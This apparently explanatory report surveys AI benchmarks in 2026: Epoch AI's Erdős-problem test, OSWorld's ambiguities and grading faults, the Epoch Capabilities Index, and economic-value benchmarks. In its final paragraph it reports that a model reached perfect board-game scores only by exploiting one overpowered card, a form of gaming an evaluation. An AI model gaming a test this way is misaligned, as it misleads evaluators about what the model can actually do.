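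Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose those he thought most important and difficult from the 652 still unsolved. The benchmark has 68 tasks, each to prove or disprove a statement written in Lean. Unlike Open Problems, it can therefore include general statements, and a false conjecture is still a solvable task. Each model gets one attempt per task, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

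Epoch tested five models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two tasks, or 3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra solved three more tasks when Epoch gave it further attempts with larger budgets and different setups.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
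| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved the two problems from its official run again on every repeated attempt. Every success on the other three cost more than $300, so the extra money probably mattered at least as much as the extra tries, and a score on this benchmark depends as much on the budget as on the model.

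The scores may also understate mathematical ability, because a model has to write its whole proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model solved another of Erdős's problems, on distances between points in the plane, its ordinary proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

Burnham and Adamczewski concluded that AI breakthroughs on important problems were "real but still fairly uncommon". They thought it remarkable that AI could solve problems of this calibre at all, but said it wasn't yet particularly likely to solve any given one, at least in Lean on a $300 budget.

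### Burnham and Litt on AI in research

Burnham had speculated in his January conversation with Litt for Epoch AI that models' weak spatial intuition might explain much of what they are good and bad at in mathematics. Many mathematicians describe their thinking as spatial or geometric, while models seem strongest where they can manipulate symbols, as in algebra and programming. He said he held this idea tentatively. It fits what happened on problem 1 of the 2025 IMO, where models used paragraphs of algebra for a step that people could see at once.

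Litt was sceptical. Mathematicians think in many different ways, he said, and there are even geometers who can't form mental images. He thought the main obstacle to models doing good research on their own, as in other fields, was that they couldn't carry out long tasks. He didn't know of any task taking a person six months that a model could do. When he asked models for ideas on deep open problems, the answers were "almost always sort of nonsense".

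Burnham saw a tension between this explanation and Litt's other complaint, that models lacked good ideas. He pointed out that planning a wedding also takes months but needs no brilliant insight. Litt agreed that the two were in tension. He said his own ideas usually came only after months with a problem, but he wasn't sure time was all they required.

Another weakness, which Burnham mentioned in May, was that Epoch AI was struggling to get suitable questions for Open Problems. He didn't think AI systems were good at finding unsolved problems that were both interesting and checkable by a program.

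### The results of autumn 2026

Five weeks after Burnham and Adamczewski called AI breakthroughs uncommon, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated 6 October, attributed them to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that the model had tried about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372. It fully solved 63% of those and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

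This success rate is close to what Epoch had measured. The 372 problems are about 9% of those the model tried, and the fully solved ones are about 6%. Astra's two successes in 68 are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI used a different model on different problems and didn't require every proof to be in Lean. But "fairly uncommon" was a fair description of the odds on any one problem, though a poor guide to how much mathematics AI was about to produce, because a company can try thousands of problems at once. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

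The release also included the number of problems tried, which answered part of the complaint about transparency. But OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders still can't repeat most of the work.

The results went well beyond the kind of mathematics that Open Problems can test. In a comment for Epoch AI that summer, Dan Romik, a member of the benchmark's editorial board, had predicted at least one dramatic AI result within a year. He expected AI breakthroughs to have short proofs and to be mostly counterexamples or rare mathematical objects, but only 21% of OpenAI's October results were counterexamples.

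On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months.

It is less clear whether AI has begun to invent new mathematical theory. In July, Epoch AI wrote that even the best AI results had so far applied known techniques, and it hoped that Open Problems would help it notice when this changed. Bloom warned that a solution's importance can take years or decades to become clear. The benchmark also couldn't have included the Riemann hypothesis, because a verifier could check a counterexample to it but not a proof, as Romik had pointed out.

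## Computer use, general capability and what scores can predict

A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, while an office task may have several acceptable ones. Burnham and a co-author encountered this difficulty in their Epoch AI review of OSWorld, a popular test of whether AI systems can use a computer.

### What OSWorld measures

A team at the University of Hong Kong released OSWorld in April 2024. For each of its 361 tasks, a model receives an instruction and a virtual machine running Ubuntu Linux. The model controls the mouse and keyboard by writing Python code. When the model stops, a program checks only the final state of the machine. About 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, and the model passes those by saying so.

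One author inspected and classified every task, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. Most of the review's percentages reflect how often the two agreed. They found the tasks realistic but small. The median task, such as filling an image's background with green, takes six actions, and only about 12% take more than 20.

Much of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, requires little clicking through windows and menus. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and in another 30%, a model can replace most of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which a model can do with a few lines of code instead of the spreadsheet program. A model's score on nearly half the benchmark could therefore rise because the model got better at programming.

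The score also depends on guessing what an instruction means. One task begins "Align the first textbox on slide 3 to the right" and continues with similar requests for slides 4 and 5. "Align" could mean moving the box or shifting the text inside it. One author found this ambiguous, while the other thought it clearly meant the text. On two of the slides, several text boxes form a single group, so "the first textbox" could mean the whole group or just the top box. The intended answer is to align the text in the top box only, so a model could fail even if it knew how to carry out every interpretation.

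The authors reasoned that at most 28% of the tasks are ambiguous, because people in the original OSWorld study completed 72%. That limit is too low if people sometimes guessed right on ambiguous tasks, as one of the authors did here.

About 10% of the tasks have serious errors. For one car-rental search, the grading program requires a noon pickup time that isn't in the instruction. Another task is to zoom out of a spreadsheet "a little bit", and the program accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. About another 10% of the tasks rely on live websites, so they can become harder or impossible when a site changes.

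Repairs to the grading programs or the task instructions cause a different problem, because a model tested after the repairs could score higher than an equally capable model tested before them. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 reported faults. The lab wrote that it had mainly changed the grading programs and had reworded tasks only when necessary. But Burnham and his co-author found that the July 2025 update had changed most of the instructions, and that the lab had since changed another 10%.

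By the time of the review, the best scores had risen from under 10% to almost 70%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), copied from the official results, listed the top system at 90.2% in August 2026. If a tenth of the tasks are still faulty, the benchmark can measure little further improvement. Claude Fable 5 scored 86% in a category for models that work only through the graphical interface, so scripting probably doesn't explain most of the progress. Scripting could still explain some of it, because the reviewers had seen models without a code tool install Python packages.

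### OSWorld 2.0

The Hong Kong team released OSWorld 2.0, a much harder successor, in June 2026. According to Epoch AI, it has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The team hosts 31 websites for the benchmark, so changes to outside sites matter less. The benchmark also includes a simulated user that answers a model's questions about unclear instructions.

Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have about 27 checkpoints on average. A model's main score is the share of tasks on which it passes every checkpoint, and it also gets a partial score for the checkpoints it passes on each task. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Opus 5 completed 44.3%, with a partial score of 77.7%. Since completed tasks earn full credit, Opus 5 must have earned about 60% of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish: (77.7 −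 44.3) / (100 − 44.3) ≈ 0.60. How useful partly finished work is depends on the task. For example, one task is to fill out a visa form, and someone would still have to finish or correct a form that is 60% right.

These scores are no easier to compare than the old ones. Snorkel AI also lists a run in which Claude Opus 5, at the same effort setting, completed only 31.4% of the tasks. A change in the benchmark may explain the gap. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, warns that the June and August releases differ in tasks and grading. It adds that Anthropic modified both for its own test of Claude Fable 5.1, which completed 41.7%.

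OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but this was a partial score on a subset of the tasks. Speed may matter more to users. OpenAI estimated that Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%. Burnham guessed in August 2026 that fast, reliable computer use would bring the next rise in AI adoption, though he couldn't say how fast or how reliable it would have to be.

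### One number for many benchmarks

OSWorld results are also part of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single capability score based on dozens of benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They predict a model's score on a benchmark with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability is two units above the difficulty should score about 88%. The slope is steeper for a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then lets the model solve many more of them.

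A computer picks the values of C, D and α that bring the predictions closest to the actual scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They described each model with one number because that was the simplest approach, though they didn't believe one number could describe a model fully. The predictions still worked well, accounting for about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

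Burnham wrote Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* after Google announced that Gemini 3 had the best scores on nineteen benchmarks. He asked why one number works so well, and used principal component analysis to investigate. The method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier components. If a few components account for most of the variation, a few numbers per model can summarize most of the differences in the table.

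He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Where a model had no score on a benchmark, he estimated one from the five most similar models, giving the closest ones the most weight.

The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, such as 0.30 for GPQA Diamond and 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, so it is close to an average of all the scores. Burnham called it general capability.

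Burnham compared the other components with those from random data to see which were meaningful. Only the second stood out, and its significance was borderline. It gave positive weights to tests of AI agents, including OSWorld, and negative weights to visual tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. He thought it looked like being good at agent tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models.

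The five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the component could just as fairly be called a contrast between two companies. Filling in missing scores may also have strengthened this contrast. If the models most like a Claude model are other Claude models, the estimates make the family look more uniform than it is.

### The deep and contingent explanations

Burnham offered two explanations for the dominant first component. In what he called the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. Early large language models seemed to fit this explanation. They learned to predict ordinary web text, then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

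In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and a developer has to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers pay to build them. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is an example from this world, since it was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. In a deep world, a rise on one benchmark is a reason to expect improvement on tasks nobody has tested or trained for. In a contingent world, developers have to put data and computing power into every gain. Burnham expected broad progress to continue in that world too, but only as long as growth and investment funded it.

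Burnham thought the Claude pattern slightly favoured the contingent explanation. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models hadn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. But he called this "not very strong evidence", since the scores would look nearly the same under either explanation. He thought developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, although they could be spending it even if training on one kind of task improved all the others.

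A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no model had trained for. If scores on it rose along with general capability, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what the models have trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Burnham also suspected that people pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which would bias the sample.

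The pattern persisted, at least in part, in Epoch AI's later data. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's overall ECI with versions based only on software or mathematics benchmarks. Most generations did better in software than their overall score predicted and worse in mathematics, though the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their overall scores. This doesn't settle Burnham's question, because Anthropic may have started training harder on mathematics, or its other training may have carried over.

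In September 2026, Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The models' three- or four-point strengths in particular fields are real but small compared with the general progress of the past two years.

### Objections to a single scale

One objection to a general score is that it depends on the choice of benchmarks, as the same figures illustrate. Astra leads overall but Fable leads in software, so an index with more software tests could reverse their order.

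Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are compared. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between categories. The second figure is high enough to suggest that a general capability affects scores across categories. But Epoch warned that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Height and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren for a similar reason, since both increase with age. Comparing models released at about the same time is a more useful way to find out whether skill at software brings skill at mathematics, and it makes differences between companies easier to see.

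Another objection is that scores have no natural unit. A benchmark's designer chooses the tasks, and if many are about equally hard, a small improvement in a model can raise its score by 20 points. A large improvement may barely change the score if few tasks are at the difficulty levels the model has newly reached. A jump in the score is therefore poor evidence that progress has sped up.

The ECI partly corrects for this by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* acknowledges that the index's unit is still arbitrary. The mathematics and software versions also can't show which field has improved faster, because Epoch scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

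Ho and colleagues compared the scale with "time horizons" from the evaluation group METR, which measure the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. This gives the scale a concrete meaning for the kinds of tasks METR used, but not for office work or research in general.

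### What a score predicts

On Epoch AI's May 2026 podcast, Burnham proposed that if a model does well on a benchmark, people can conclude that it will do well on similar tasks, as long as nobody trained it on the test. A high score on GPQA means that a model can answer self-contained, graduate-level science questions, including ones that only a specialist could answer. It doesn't show how much the model would help a working scientist.

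The rule suits a contingent world but would be too cautious in a deep one. Burnham allowed that people could currently get away with generalising a little further, since coding agents had proved useful for work that didn't obviously resemble the tests. He added that AI companies might be training on many more kinds of tasks than outsiders could see.

Adamczewski, the podcast's other guest, replied that it is hard to say what counts as similar. The two versions of OSWorld support his point. Both consist of realistic desktop tasks, but Claude Fable 5 completed 86% of the first, while its successor completed 41.7% of the second.

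Adamczewski's own example was GDPval, OpenAI's collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The paper that introduced it, *GDPval* (2025), opens with the debate over how AI could affect the labour market. Adamczewski said that its makers had wanted an early indicator of automation, but that productivity statistics hadn't reflected the rising scores. Burnham thought the makers had been misled by the name's pun on GDP. He saw a high GDPval score as evidence that AI can do self-contained digital tasks. This matched his experience of having AI write reports that would take him less than a day.

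Adamczewski wasn't fully persuaded. He said that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that scored 50% on GPQA to affect the economy much more than such systems did. He thought this kind of surprise kept happening, perhaps because long, messy work is inherently hard to fit into a benchmark.

Burnham replied that people had always expected too much of benchmarks, and that investment and revenue showed AI's effects were already large. This answers only part of the objection. Revenue is good evidence that AI is useful, but investment partly reflects what people expect it to do later. His rule keeps people from making bad economic forecasts but doesn't help them make good ones, which is part of what they want from a benchmark like GDPval.

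### Benchmarks of economic value

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) applied this kind of caution to GDPval and two similar tests. Florian Brand is a PhD student at Trier University who works on AI evaluation.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average human time | Grader | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours | People | 4% |
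| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | Language model with a checklist | 30% |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | People | 74% |

The GDPval figure means graders preferred the AI's work to a professional's 60% of the time and called it a tie another 14%. Task length doesn't explain the order of the scores, since APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but a much lower score than GDPval. The APEX-Agents designers revised the tasks to make them harder for models and added irrelevant files. The Remote Labor Index score may be too low because of the software provided. For example, some projects call for Photoshop files, but Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux machine some of the models used.

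In all three benchmarks, a model receives one fixed instruction and submits its work, without the questions and feedback of an ordinary job. It also doesn't need to know a company's policies or strategy. Brand and Burnham concluded that even perfect scores wouldn't mean AI could replace whole jobs. They expected workers to spend less time doing tasks and more time delegating and checking them, as programmers had begun to do with coding agents.

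### Burnham's proposals

GDPval may soon be saturated, but Burnham values even benchmarks that are saturated on release. MirrorCode, in which a model must rebuild a program from its documentation without seeing the source code, nearly was. Adamczewski had meant it to be very hard, but AI systems could do many of the tasks before its release, including one that he guessed would take an engineer several weeks. Burnham saw this as a win. To avoid wasting effort, he suggested releasing a few of the harder tasks early and moving to another project if models solved them.

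In his May 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, he argued that new reasoning benchmarks should drop at least one of four traditional features:

- **Text only.** Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models in which step of the instructions each part first appeared. The best models got about 40% right.
- **Short tasks.** He suggested long runs of strategy card games, or building a C compiler as good as the ones people use.
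- **Easy grading.** AI systems could enter short-story contests or submit papers to law reviews, where people already judge each other's work, as they do at the IMO.
- **Tasks that experts can do.** Designers can use unsolved problems, or ask for improvements to software that have no obvious upper limit.

He was less interested in trick questions, although GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed his favourite one from a school-level mathematics test. He suspected that a model would usually catch such a slip during a longer task.

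In August he turned from the design of benchmarks to their purpose, and posed nine questions for Epoch AI whose answers he thought would determine AI's effect on the world. One was whether AI can do a whole job. His favourite test of this was Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. Another was why benchmark scores are correlated. He still considered this an open question, but now suggested that the common factor might be something like human IQ, or the length of text over which a model can keep reasoning coherently. He also noted that models had improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret, which they had probably never trained on. That is some evidence of the generalisation he had doubted would occur in a contingent world, though puzzles are very different from most paid work.

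He also asked whether AI can learn from experience during use, because tests run before a model's release can't establish the limit of its abilities if it keeps improving afterward. He and Benjamin Ou had published a test of this for Epoch AI in July 2026, in which models played the board game *Earthborne Rangers* 30 times. The models showed no improvement and scored far below expert players. By October, GPT-6 Astra was getting a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, but only by exploiting a single overpowered card, which Epoch has now banned.
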